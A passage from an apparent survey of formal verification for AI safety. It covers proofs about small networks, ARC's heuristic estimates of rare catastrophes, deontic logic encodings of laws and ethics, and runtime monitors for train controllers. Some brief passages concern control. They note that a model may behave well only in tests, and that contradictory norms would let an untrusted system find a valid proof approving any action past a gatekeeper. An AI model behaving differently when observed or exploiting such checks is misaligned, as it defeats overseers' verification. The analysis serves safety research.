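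Gross and colleagues also tried to shorten the part of the proof that handles the attention scores. The 64 × 64 table of scores is almost entirely one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next one. Replacing the table with this pattern and a bound on the remainder gave an accuracy bound of 67.5%. Such bounds tended to be better for networks whose tables were closer to the single pattern. They found no similar shortcut for the copying table, which they attribute partly to not understanding how the network copies 64 numbers using only 32 dimensions.

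This is good evidence that understanding a network can shorten proofs about it. But the bound got weaker as the proofs got shorter, and proofs about a large model have to be short, because nobody can run a language model on every possible prompt. The proven property is also an average over sequences, so it offers little protection if an attacker chooses the sequence.

### Small errors that nobody can explain

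An explanation never matches a trained network exactly, and what it leaves out looks like noise. In one attempt at a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the tables that produce the attention scores. Each simplification caused only a small error. But when they assumed that these errors combine in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy they could guarantee became trivial.

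Suppose a unit adds 1,000 errors, each 0.01 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. The total is typically around 0.3, because most of them cancel. If a proof can't rule out that they all have the same sign, it has to allow for a total of 10, about 32 times as much. If this happens at each of four layers, the proof has to allow for an error about a million times larger than the typical one.

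Multiplying out the tables and computing the actual error avoids this, but the shorter proof was meant to save that work. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why the errors cancel. If they are right, AI could try thousands of strategies where people tried 102 and still find no short proof. The theorem itself is easy to state, since "returns the largest of four numbers" is about as clear as a specification can be.

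### Permutations and clock arithmetic

The networks that find a maximum have no ReLU layers, which hold a large share of the weights in most transformers. Two follow-ups in late 2024 dealt with these layers, but still in networks trained on small mathematical tasks.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, and so 14,400 pairs. Their proof uses an idealised network that exactly follows their explanation of how the trained network works. If the right answer leads in the idealised network, and the trained network's scores differ from the idealised ones by too little to reverse that lead, the trained network must be right too. The idealised network treats all pairs alike, so running it on one pair establishes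 its lead on all of them.

For 45 of the 100 networks, this method proved an accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time brute force takes. It proved nothing for roughly half of the networks, many of which turned out to differ from the explanation in ways the team could identify, so the failed proofs had exposed gaps in the team's understanding.

Wu and colleagues also tested an explanation that other researchers had published for the same task, and it gave a bound of 0% for every network. Those researchers had tested it by changing a network's internal activity and observing the effect. When Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network that they knew the explanation couldn't describe correctly, the results again seemed to support it. An explanation can therefore pass such tests and still be too incomplete to support a proof, although a 0% bound can also result from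 a poorly constructed proof.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59, much as a clock adds hours. Its ReLU layer has 512 units and about 130,000 weights. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the layer approximately computes

```
∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ   =   (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c))
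```

for a few values of k, with φ running over a full circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each unit acts like one rectangle in the usual approximation of an area under a curve, with its own angle φ and its own width. Since the curve's slope never exceeds 2, one can bound the error of all the rectangles from the angles and widths alone, without running the network on any input.

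The bound holds for all possible inputs, but it is loose. It guarantees a relative error of at most 48% to 70%, depending on k, while the actual error is between 3% and 5%. Yip and colleagues could see that the overestimates and underestimates from neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, but they had no efficient way to prove how much. The bound also covers only how closely the layer follows the formula, not how often the whole network gives the right answer, although this network is in fact always right.

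### Proving that a circuit matches the network

A more recent approach uses verification to check an explanation. In an image classifier, a circuit is a subset of the units or filters that is supposed to account for the network's behaviour on some inputs. Researchers usually test a circuit by switching off everything else, for example by setting it to zero, and comparing the outputs on a sample. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require a match on every input near the chosen images:

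```
for every z within ε of a chosen image,
    the outputs of circuit(z) and network(z) differ by at most δ
```

The proof joins the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The network verifier α,β-CROWN then checks whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than δ. A search removes parts one at a time and keeps each removal only if the verifier can still prove that the outputs stay within δ of each other.

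On CIFAR-10, only 46.5% of the circuits found by ordinary sampling matched the network throughout the region, and on handwritten digits 19.2% did. The new method's circuits all match by construction and are only slightly larger, averaging 19 filters on CIFAR-10 instead of 16. But finding one took about 50 minutes on average, compared with a quarter of a second for sampling.

Hadad and colleagues also examine what it means for a circuit to be as small as possible. A circuit might have three parts that compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, each 0 or 1, and output 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing any single part changes the output, but removing both copies of x₁ does not, so a search that tries one removal at a time would stop too early. They prove that this can't happen if adding parts to a matching circuit never spoils the match, and they give conditions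 under which that is true.

This work makes explanations much more trustworthy, but it has the limits of the verifier it uses. The networks are small image classifiers from the verification competition, including a small ResNet (a network with shortcuts between layers). The guarantee covers only inputs near chosen images, and people still have to inspect the circuit to work out what it computes.

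### Training networks to be readable

Training a network that people can understand may be easier than deciphering one afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers while forcing most of their weights to be zero. For a set of simple tasks, the circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predict text about equally well. Deleting the few units in a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, so the network did depend on them.

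*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks. The comparison included Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters. A single weight may still take part in several circuits and do something different in each.

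Sparsity should help with proofs because it leaves fewer errors to add up. If a unit receives 10 inputs instead of 1,000, the worst-case total error is about 3 times the typical error instead of 32. After four layers, the factor is about 100 instead of a million. These figures are rough. The evidence in both papers comes from experiments on the networks, so nobody has yet guaranteed a property of a sparse language model this way. Gao and colleagues can also attach a sparse network to an existing ordinary one, using linear maps to translate between the two networks' internal activity. A proof about the sparse network would then apply to the original only as far as someone could bound the translation errors.

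### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, handles compounding errors differently. It describes its aim as combining mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, but it no longer insists on proof. Instead, it assumes that errors don't line up unless there is a known reason for them to. In the example of the 1,000 errors, this gives a total of around 0.3 instead of 10. The Center calls such reasoning a heuristic argument, and the assumption behind it the presumption of independence.

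The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, illustrates this with a problem about prime factors. Each number up to 2³⁰ counts as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the problem is to find the average of these values.

Suppose somebody checks 1,000 of them and finds 520 even and 480 odd, a total of 40. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000 = 0.04, because it assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. A heuristic argument instead presumes that even and odd are equally common and that the results for different numbers are independent. The unchecked numbers then contribute 0, and the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. Mathematicians have proved that even and odd balance out in the long run. The account treats the independence as unproved but says that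 it would follow from the Riemann Hypothesis. Strictly, the hypothesis gives a weaker result that is enough here. It implies that the total stays almost as small as it would if someone had tossed a coin for each number.

The Alignment Research Center wants to apply this kind of reasoning to the probability that a model does something catastrophic. The Center's *Competing with sampling* explains that random tests are extremely slow at estimating that probability if catastrophes are rare. A model may also behave well only in tests, so the Center's methods never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

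A proof that the probability of a catastrophe is at most 1 in 10,000 can be wrong only if part of the trusted base is wrong, but a heuristic estimate of 1 in 10,000 can be far too low without any sign of the error in the calculation. Suppose a system has two safeguards, each of which fails on one prompt in 1,000. If we assume the failures are independent, we estimate that both safeguards fail on one prompt in a million. If both actually fail on the same prompts, such as those in a rare language, the true figure is one in 1,000.

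### The newest results

The best-developed example is the estimator in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP is a plain layered network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The estimator uses such a network's weights to predict its average output over random inputs that follow a bell curve, without running the network on any of them.

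It works through the network layer by layer and keeps a summary of how the activity is distributed. The simplest summary consists of means, variances and correlations, which describe a bell curve completely. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the network computes

```
ReLU( ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) )
```

The inner difference has mean 0 and variance 0.68. If it followed a bell curve, the average output would be 0.33. The true average is 0.28, because the difference isn't bell-shaped and is often exactly 0. Higher-order cumulants measure how a distribution departs from a bell curve, and tracking more of them improves the estimate. In a wide network with random weights, these departures are small because each unit adds up many nearly independent inputs.

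For a network of width n and fixed depth, Wu and colleagues prove that their method needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same average error, as long as the required error is fairly small. The theorem assumes that the function applied at each unit is a polynomial. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. These factors count arithmetic operations, and the current code spends most of its running time on steps that add little to that count.

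The results for rare events are more directly relevant to safety. The team estimated the probability that an output exceeds a threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. For probabilities around 1 in 570,000, the typical error was under 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would almost always miss such an event and give an estimate of 0.

The theorem is proved, but it bounds only the average error over all random choices of weights, not the error for any one network. Trained weights aren't random, and their departures from randomness are what make the network useful. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, it worked slightly less well than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the network stopped being random as it learned. *ARC's research agenda*, an outside critique, treats the estimator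 for random networks as the programme's one concrete result. The Alignment Research Center has since announced methods for a wider family of averages, those of random products. It has also announced a public contest to improve its algorithms, but that contest is about random networks too.

To extend the method to trained networks, the Center hopes to find whatever structure makes the presumption of independence fail and give it to the estimator as advice. In the example of the two safeguards, the advice would be that both are weak in the same language. The Center's researchers conjecture that such a structure always exists when a heuristic estimate is badly wrong. They also expect the finished weights may not be enough to find it, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. The Center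 therefore plans to watch training and record each structure as it forms.

No worked example of this exists yet. The Alignment Research Center account states that "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign. Even a perfect estimator would need a formal definition of good and catastrophic outputs, which the account describes as the most neglected part of the agenda.

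## Can moral and legal norms be written in higher-order logic?

A developer could start from norms that people already have, such as laws and moral principles, instead of inventing a definition of "catastrophic". Many of these norms cover what should happen after someone has broken another norm. For example, a company that has processed personal data illegally has a duty to erase it. The specifications in the earlier examples don't cover what should happen after a violation, so a program that returns the wrong maximum has simply failed.

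Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, has many competing versions. Higher-order logic can encode a wide range of them.

### Obligation as a function

A possible world is a complete way that things could be. Ordinary logic treats a sentence as true or false. To host deontic logic, one treats it as a function of type World → bool, which returns true for the worlds in which the sentence holds. Words such as "not" and "if" then also become functions, and so does "it ought to be that":

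```
not p         =  λw. ¬ p w
if p then q   =  λw. p w → q w
O p           =  λw. ∀v. R w v → p v
```

Here "λw." introduces a function that takes a world w and returns the value of the expression after the dot. R w v means that v is ideal relative to w, so everybody in v does what the norms of w require. "Jones ought to pay his rent" is true in our world if he pays it in every world that is ideal relative to ours, whether or not he pays it here.

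The obligation operator O takes one function and returns another, so its type is (World → bool) → (World → bool), which Church's simple type theory allows. Once a user enters these definitions in Isabelle/HOL, its provers work for deontic logic without changes to the kernel. Quantifiers over people, actions or purposes can be defined similarly. Definitions like these can't introduce a contradiction, but the norms that people add as axioms can.

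The standard system of deontic logic requires at least one world to be ideal from each world. It has two main laws:

```
K:   O(if p then q)  and  O p   together imply   O q
D:   O p  and  O(not p)   are never both true
```

K holds because if both "if p then q" and p are true in every ideal world, so is q. D holds because otherwise p and "not p" would both have to be true in the same ideal world.

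### Jones and his neighbours

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm found that the standard system can't handle a simple story. Jones ought to help his neighbours. If he helps, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't help, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't help. These four statements are clearly consistent, and none of them follows from the others. The obvious translation is

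```
1.  O help
2.  O (help → tell)
3.  ¬help → O ¬tell
4.  ¬help
```

Lines 1 and 2 give O tell by K, and lines 3 and 4 give O ¬tell. D rules out having both, so the four lines are inconsistent. Since anything follows from a contradiction, they also imply that Jones ought to do anything at all, including harm his neighbours.

Other translations avoid the contradiction but lose part of the story. If line 2 becomes help → O tell, it follows from line 4, because Jones doesn't help, so it adds nothing. If line 3 becomes O(¬help → ¬tell), it follows from line 1, because Jones helps in every ideal world and the condition never applies. Line 1 also implies O(¬help → tell), which is the opposite advice, for the same reason.

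The standard system only separates ideal worlds from the rest. Once Jones has failed to help, every remaining world is non-ideal, and R contains no information about which of them are less bad. Dyadic deontic logic ranks the worlds instead. For this story the ranking could be

```
best     helps, tells
         helps, doesn't tell
         doesn't help, doesn't tell
worst    doesn't help, tells
```

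Obligation now takes two arguments. O(q | p) means that q ought to hold given p, and it is true if q holds in the best of the worlds where p holds. With v ≥ u for "v is at least as good as u", the definition in higher-order logic is

```
O(q | p)  =  λw. ∀v. ( p v  ∧  ∀u. (p u → v ≥ u) )  →  q v
```

In the best world of all, Jones helps. In the best world where he helps, he tells the neighbours, and in the best world where he doesn't help, he doesn't tell them. All three obligations are therefore true together, even if Jones stays at home.

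The drawback is that one can no longer derive an unconditional obligation from a conditional one and the fact that its condition holds. For example, O(¬tell | ¬help) and ¬help do not imply that Jones unconditionally ought not to tell. His unconditional obligation is still to tell, since he does so in the best world of all. To find out what he should do now, somebody has to decide which facts to treat as settled and put them into the condition. A dyadic logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones builds this step into the logic by separating ideal obligations from actual ones, which depend on what is still possible.

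### LogiKEy and the duty to kill Mary

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework for encoding norms in higher-order logic using Isabelle/HOL. A user chooses a deontic logic, writes a legal or moral theory in it, and applies the theory to cases. In the intended use, an AI planner proposes an action, and a separate reasoner checks it against the written norms, regardless of how the planner chose it, before the system carries it out.

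One of their tests has the structure of Chisholm's story. European data protection law requires companies to process personal data lawfully and to erase any data they have processed unlawfully. A separate agreement with a customer requires the company to keep data it has processed lawfully. The company has processed some of Peter's data unlawfully.

With the standard system, Isabelle's model finder couldn't find a situation in which all of this holds, and a prover derived a contradiction within milliseconds. The provers also proved that the company ought to erase the data, that it ought not to erase it, and that somebody ought to kill Mary, who has nothing to do with the case. Benzmüller and colleagues then switched to Lennart Åqvist's system E, a dyadic logic that takes about 30 lines to encode. This time the model finder found a situation in which all the rules hold, and another in which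 they hold and nobody has a duty to kill Mary.

Contradictory norms would undermine any gatekeeper that accepts actions with a valid proof that the norms permit them. If the norms contradict each other, such a proof exists for every action, and the kernel will correctly accept it. In a code of thousands of rules, a contradiction could go unnoticed for years. Proof search that takes little compute makes it easier for an untrusted system to find one, but the people who wrote the rules can also use it to look for contradictions before the system does.

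People supplied all the rules and facts in this test, including the fact that the company had acted unlawfully. In the file, "processed lawfully" is just a name for a property, with no definition. A court can take years to decide whether a company's conduct has that property.

The encoding could also misrepresent the logic it encodes. A proof that a formula is valid in the original logic exactly if its translation is valid in higher-order logic would rule this out. For system E, such a proof exists, but only on paper. *Many Logics, One Methodology* (Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto, 2026) reports that Isabelle has now checked proofs of this kind for propositional and first-order modal logic, the family to which the standard system belongs. It reports none yet for the dyadic logics. AI agents could probably help with these, because the statement to prove is already precise.

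### Gewirth's argument for rights

The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must, to be consistent, accept that all agents have a right to freedom and well-being. He called this the Principle of Generic Consistency. An agent who acts for a purpose regards that purpose as good. Agents need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so each must regard them as necessary goods and claim a right to them. The same reasoning applies to every other agent. Kornai proposed in 2014 that this principle could keep a highly capable AI system safe, because a system that recognised itself and humans as agents would contradict itself by denying human rights.

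Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) formalised Gewirth's argument in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*. They combined Carmo and Jones's logic with a logic for words such as "I", because Gewirth argues from the agent's own point of view. They needed higher-order quantifiers for claims about every purpose an agent might have.

Isabelle confirmed that the conclusion follows from their axioms, and can recheck the whole proof in under a second on a laptop. The model finder showed that the axioms don't contradict each other. But Gewirth's argument as he wrote it had gaps, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add premises to close them:

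- If something is possible, then it ought to be the case, given that it is necessarily good from some agent's point of view.
- Somebody interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state is not actually possible.
- Whatever ought to be the case also ought to be possible.

The machine didn't test whether these premises are true, and much of the argument depends on the first. It moves from what an agent considers good to what ought to be, a step that a sceptic would reject. The second is hard to accept as written, because it implies that if an earthquake makes somebody's well-being impossible, some individual has interfered with it.

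The consistency check is also limited. It rules out a contradiction in the axioms, but its model contains only one individual, so there is nobody else whose rights could conflict with that person's. Even a perfect proof would not do what Kornai hoped, because the theorem is about what an agent is committed to accepting, and an AI system can act against its commitments without making the theorem false.

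In 2019, automated provers could already handle every step of the proof, so the difficult part of this work was choosing axioms that a follower of Gewirth would recognise.

### Kant's universal law, and a misplaced quantifier

Immanuel Kant's Formula of Universal Law tells people to act only on principles that they could also will everyone to follow. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) adds this formula as an axiom to LogiKEy's version of Carmo and Jones's logic, in about 100 lines. A principle, which Kant calls a maxim, consists of circumstances, an act and a goal. An example is "when short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan, to get some easy money". If everyone did this, lenders would stop lending and nobody would reach the goal. The axiom prohibits any well-formed maxim that would fail in this way if everyone adopted it.

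This follows one reading of Kant, by the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, which a human had to choose. Singh also supplied definitions of lying and joking, and the premise that if everyone utters a falsehood, nobody believes it. Isabelle then proved that Kant's rule prohibits lying but permits joking, as well as lying to a murderer who asks where his victim is. The model finder showed that the axiom is consistent. The formalisation passed all eight of Singh's tests of faithfulness to Kant, while an earlier attempt by Moshe Kroy passed two.

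But the definition of "well-formed" appears to contain a mistake. It is meant to exclude empty maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", in which the circumstances already include the act and the goal. The printed definition amounts to

```
in every world:   ¬(C → G)   and   ¬(C → A)
```

An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So this definition requires that, in every possible world, the circumstances hold and the agent neither performs the act nor reaches the goal. The intended condition requires only some world where the circumstances hold but the agent doesn't perform the act, and some world where they hold but the agent doesn't reach the goal.

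If nobody ever performs the act, "everyone adopts this maxim" is false everywhere. That makes "if everyone adopts it, it fails" automatically true, so the axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim, including one about telling jokes. The printed proof about lying is consistent with this explanation, since it cites the fact that the maxim is well-formed but not the definition of lying or the premise about trust. According to a comment in the proof about the murderer, that proof doesn't use its common-sense premises either.

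The argument against lying should still work with a corrected definition. If everyone lies in the given circumstances, nobody believes the lie, so a liar who needs to be believed can't achieve their goal. The results about permission would need more work. The axiom only states when a maxim is wrong, so showing that it doesn't prohibit a maxim doesn't prove that the maxim is permissible.

The unused premises revealed the problem, which the consistency check and the eight tests had missed even though Isabelle worked correctly. Checking any formalised norm for unused premises takes little effort, because a proof assistant can list the facts that a proof relies on, and nobody has to understand the proof.

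Even with a corrected version, people would still have to describe each situation as a maxim, and the verdict can depend on how they describe it. Singh gives the example "when my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money". This maxim passes the test because hardly anyone would trust others less if only people named John Doe lied. Excluding it requires a rule about which circumstances are morally relevant, and nobody has formalised one.

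### Can a fixed text capture plural and changing values?

These formalisations assume that people can write the right norms down and then leave them alone. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed formal statement of values is enough to align a highly autonomous AI system, whether the statement is a reward function or a list of principles. The argument has three premises:

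- Facts about what people choose do not determine what they ought to choose.
- Human values such as liberty and equality often have no common scale on which to weigh them.
- A capable system changes the world it acts in, and with it the meaning of the terms in its specification.

The first premise is a serious problem for a system that learns values from human behaviour, but a much smaller one for hand-written norms. Gewirth's premises and Kant's formula already contain an "ought", so nobody has to derive it from data. Societies still have to decide who chooses the norms, and they do that through politics rather than logic.

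If the second premise is true, it rules out a single score for every outcome. However, a deontic logic needs no such score, and system E doesn't even require every pair of worlds to be comparable. In system E, a best world must be at least as good as every alternative. If two leading worlds are incomparable, neither qualifies, so there is no best world. Every statement about the best worlds is then vacuously true, which makes everything obligatory, including opposites. The solution is to count a world as best if no other is strictly better. Both worlds then qualify, and only what they have in common is obligatory.

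*Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy* (2020) uses a logic of preferences to formalise a theory of how legal reasoning balances competing values.

Spizzirri replies that a system still has to act, so it must weigh the values, choose arbitrarily or ask a human every time. This is a good objection to deriving the single right action from a specification. It has less force against a specification that only forbids actions, because the system can choose arbitrarily among the rest without breaking a rule.

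The third premise is the hardest to answer. Suppose a specification requires an AI assistant to get a user's consent, defined as explicit approval. Over time, users grow so close to the assistant that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. Every formal check still succeeds, but approval is no longer good evidence of consent. People could amend the definition, as legislatures amend laws. Spizzirri objects that this only replaces one frozen text with a newer one. That is true, but it matters more for "consent", which may need frequent amendment as the concept changes, than for "dead", which has changed rather little.

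Spizzirri adds that the usual remedies undermine each other. For example, keeping several values separate helps with the lack of a common scale, but only if each value keeps its meaning. The argument addresses only known remedies, and Spizzirri concedes that it doesn't prove every fixed specification must fail. The paper also accepts fixed specifications for bounded tools that people monitor from outside, which could well include a controller for a power grid.

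Spizzirri's proposed alternative is a system whose values keep developing through its dealings with people. A verifier would have much less to prove about such a system. One could still try to verify the process that changes those values, but Spizzirri acknowledges that the rules for monitoring that process could become a fixed specification too.

### Is a complete specification of harm impossible?

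Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims a stronger result. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and I the information in a specification. The theorem is

```
I(O; I)  <  H(O)
```

The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain someone is about whether a situation is harmful before consulting the specification. The mutual information I(O; I) is the amount by which the specification reduces that uncertainty. If the inequality holds, some uncertainty remains after consulting the specification.

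The proof sketch has two steps. First, the true classification is external to the specification, "so it contains information not present in I". Second, a complete specification would leave out no such information, so no specification can be complete. The first step assumes the conclusion, because something can exist outside a specification and still be fully described by it. People had a concept of the largest number in a list long before anybody wrote the two conditions that define it, and those conditions capture it completely. Harm may be different, but the sketch gives no argument that it is. Young compares the result to the halting problem, but the sketch doesn't use any undecidability theorem.

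Young's better argument is that people mean different things by "harm". In an emergency, one doctor may think that treating five moderately injured patients minimises harm, while another may prefer to treat one severely injured patient. No single rule can match both judgments. This is a limit, but it also applies to human doctors and written laws. A society that has to act anyway picks a rule despite the disagreement.

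Young also proposes I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of safety, with higher values meaning better alignment. But this ratio measures how informative a rule is, not how safe it is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible actions are harmful, and a rule forbids 100 actions, including those 10. The rule permits no harmful actions, but its ratio is only about 0.42. A rule that permitted exactly the 10 harmful actions and forbade all the others would score 1, the maximum.

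### Specifying only severe harms

The cautious rule suggests how a defender can resist both arguments. A specification doesn't need to match harm exactly. It is enough that

```
∀a ( SeverelyHarmful(a) → Forbidden(a) )
```

where people define only Forbidden formally, and make it somewhat too broad. The antibiotic controller is an example. Doctors can't say exactly which drug concentration will injure a given patient, but they can choose a limit that is low enough for nearly everyone. Nobody can prove that the limit is low enough without a formal definition of injury, so this part remains a medical judgement. It is a far easier judgement than what harm is in general, and people with very different values can agree on it.

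A formal definition of Forbidden works best where a measurable quantity can stand in for the harm. For a chatbot that might help somebody build a weapon, a definition broad enough to be safe might cover most of biology, while a narrower one needs a predicate for dangerous help that nobody has been able to connect to a network's activity.

A rule set that prohibits only a short list of severe harms also permits everything that isn't on the list. Young describes a robot that obeys all its rules and still causes psychological harm because no rule prohibits it. A system that optimises hard for some goal could cause unlisted harms systematically, since it isn't penalised for them.

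Forbidding too much is also dangerous when doing nothing causes harm. If every option open to a hospital will leave some patient worse off, a rule that forbids them all gives the doctors no guidance. Like Jones after he has failed to help, they need a ranking of the remaining options. The disagreement between the two doctors then returns, and somebody has to decide whether five moderate injuries are worse than one severe injury.

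## Does a proof about a model of the world hold in the world?

The theorem about antibiotic doses protects patients only if the drug behaves in their bodies roughly as the model assumes. Every theorem about the consequences of an AI system's actions depends on a similar assumption, because it is about a mathematical model of the world, and nobody can prove that the model matches the world.

This condition can matter far more than the theorem. Suppose a proof shows that a controller causes serious harm with a probability of at most one in a million if the model is right, and engineers are 99% sure that it is right. If the model is wrong, the proof gives no limit at all, so the calculation has to allow for certain harm:

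```
P(harm)  ≤  0.99 × 0.000001  +  0.01 × 1  ≈  0.010001
```

The overall bound is about 1%, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the model. A better proof that lowers the proven bound from one in a million to one in a billion reduces the overall bound by only about 0.0001 percentage points. Raising confidence in the model from 99% to 99.9% reduces it to about 0.1%. Faster proof search can't provide that confidence, which has to come from experiments, the record of similar models and expert judgement. Proofs were meant to reduce the need for this kind of evidence.

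The 1% is an upper bound because a wrong model may be wrong in a harmless way. Engineers can lower the bound by adding a monitor that detects when the world departs from the model. If it detects 99 of every 100 dangerous departures early enough for a safe fallback to work, the second term shrinks to 0.01 × 0.01 and the bound falls to about one in 10,000.

### A train that has to stop in time

This approach works best in physical control, where the relevant physics is simple and well tested. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the example of a train that must not pass a certain point on the track. The theorem has this form:

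```
Init  →  [ (Control; Motion)* ] Safe
```

If Init holds at the start, Safe holds after any number of rounds in which the controller acts and the train then moves. The formula belongs to differential dynamic logic, which combines programs with the differential equations that describe motion. People prove such formulas in the proof assistant KeYmaera X. In *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer (2019) estimates that under 2,000 lines of its code must be correct for its proofs to be trusted, though KeYmaera X also relies on outside solvers for arithmetic.

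Let x be the train's position, v its speed, e the point it must not pass, and B the rate at which it slows down under full braking. It needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop, so the proof uses the claim

```
x + v²/(2B)  ≤  e
```

Full braking preserves this claim, because each metre the train travels shortens the distance it still needs by a metre. Accelerating is riskier. If the controller decides once every T seconds and can accelerate at rate A, the train may speed up only if it could still stop after doing so for T seconds:

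```
x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)  ≤  e
```

A train travelling at 20 metres per second, with B = 1, A = 0.5 and T = 1, needs 200 metres to stop and may accelerate only if at least 230.4 metres remain. If 215 metres remain, a monitor would reject a request to accelerate and would apply the brakes instead.

The driver can be a neural network of any size, since the proof doesn't depend on its weights. The monitor does the same job as the version of Dalrymple's gatekeeper that checks each action, and the proof uses the same induction.

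But B is an assumption. If the rails are wet and the train slows at only 0.8, it needs 250 metres to stop. A train that starts braking 200 metres before the limit will pass the limit at about 9 metres per second, and the theorem will still be true. An engineer who expects wet rails can set B to 0.7, which raises the stopping distance to 286 metres and lets the theorem cover both wet and dry track. Trains then have to brake earlier, and somebody still has to establish that the brakes always slow the train at 0.7 or more.

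### Checking the model while the system runs

Platzer points out that renaming a verified file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" doesn't make any car safer. A tool called ModelPlex addresses the possible mismatch between a verified model and the real system by deriving two monitors from a safety proof, along with proofs that the monitors are correct. The controller monitor checks whether the model permits the next action, as in the train example. The model monitor checks whether sensor readings fit the model's equations.

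The verified bouncing-ball model assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. Its model monitor therefore checks, among other things, that

```
2g(x′ − x)  =  v² − (v′)²
```

where x and v are the height and speed before a step, x′ and v′ are the values after it, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A real ball loses energy at every bounce and fails the check, so the monitor exposes a false assumption that the proof could not. Real sensors are also inaccurate, and *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose state people can observe only in part.

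Researchers have used the method on larger systems than trains. A program that wrote out every decision of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes the ACAS Xu networks, would have needed about half a trillion cases. Platzer describes how the team instead proved general conditions for safe advice and separately compared the system's decisions with them.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) examines what an agent that learns by trial and error should do when its model turns out to be wrong. As long as observations fit the model, the agent may choose only verified actions, and Fulton and Platzer proved that it stays safe both during and after learning. When observations no longer fit, the agent may choose any action and tries to learn its way back to conditions the model covers. No guarantee applies in the meantime, because the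 actions were verified using the model that failed. In preliminary experiments, rewarding the agent for getting closer to conditions the model covers reduced the number of unsafe states.

A fixed fallback, such as full braking, is usually sensible, and many engineers would prefer it, but it also rests on assumptions. On wet rails, the monitor detects the weak brakes only once the train is braking, when there may be too little track left and no better action to try. In a 2019 follow-up, the system starts with several candidate models, permits only actions that are safe under all of them, and then discards each model whose predictions fail. This is much safer if one of the candidates is right or can be modified to fit.

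There must also be a safe state to return to. Stopping can make a train safe but isn't possible for an aircraft in flight, and an AI system that has sent someone the design of a virus can't undo that.

### A shield that learns about the brakes

A very cautious model keeps a train safe but makes it slow. Feng and colleagues let the monitor start with cautious assumptions and relax them as measurements come in. In their second train example, the actual acceleration is θ·u + φ, where u is the acceleration the controller commands and θ and φ are unknown. The monitor relies only on braking that is nearly certain to be available, which is the lowest plausible θ times B, minus the highest plausible φ.

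Suppose at first θ could be as low as 0.7 and φ as high as 0.1. With B = 1, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.6, and a train at 20 metres per second needs 333 metres to stop. If measurements later show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ at most 0.05, the guaranteed rate rises to 0.85 and the stopping distance falls to 235 metres.

Measurements contain noise, so each new limit has a small chance of being wrong. The system therefore starts with a maximum total failure probability, typically one in a million, and each update uses up part of it. Once none is left, the limits stop improving but remain in force. Feng and colleagues prove that the entire run is safe with a probability of at least 1 minus this maximum. They also make the learning agent choose which measurements to use before it has access to them, because it could otherwise keep only the favourable ones.

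The theorem requires a "compatible" environment, in which the formula for the acceleration is right and the measurement errors are independent and follow a known distribution. If a sensor's typical error is 0.1, a limit based on a single reading needs a safety margin of about 0.48 to be wrong only one time in a million. Averaging 100 readings reduces the margin to about 0.048. But if the sensor always reads 0.1 too low, averaging doesn't remove that error, and the limit with the smaller margin is almost certainly wrong. The budget is therefore only the first term in the calculation above. An engineer who is 99% sure that the sensor has no such fault still gets an overall bound of about 1%.

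### Barrier functions

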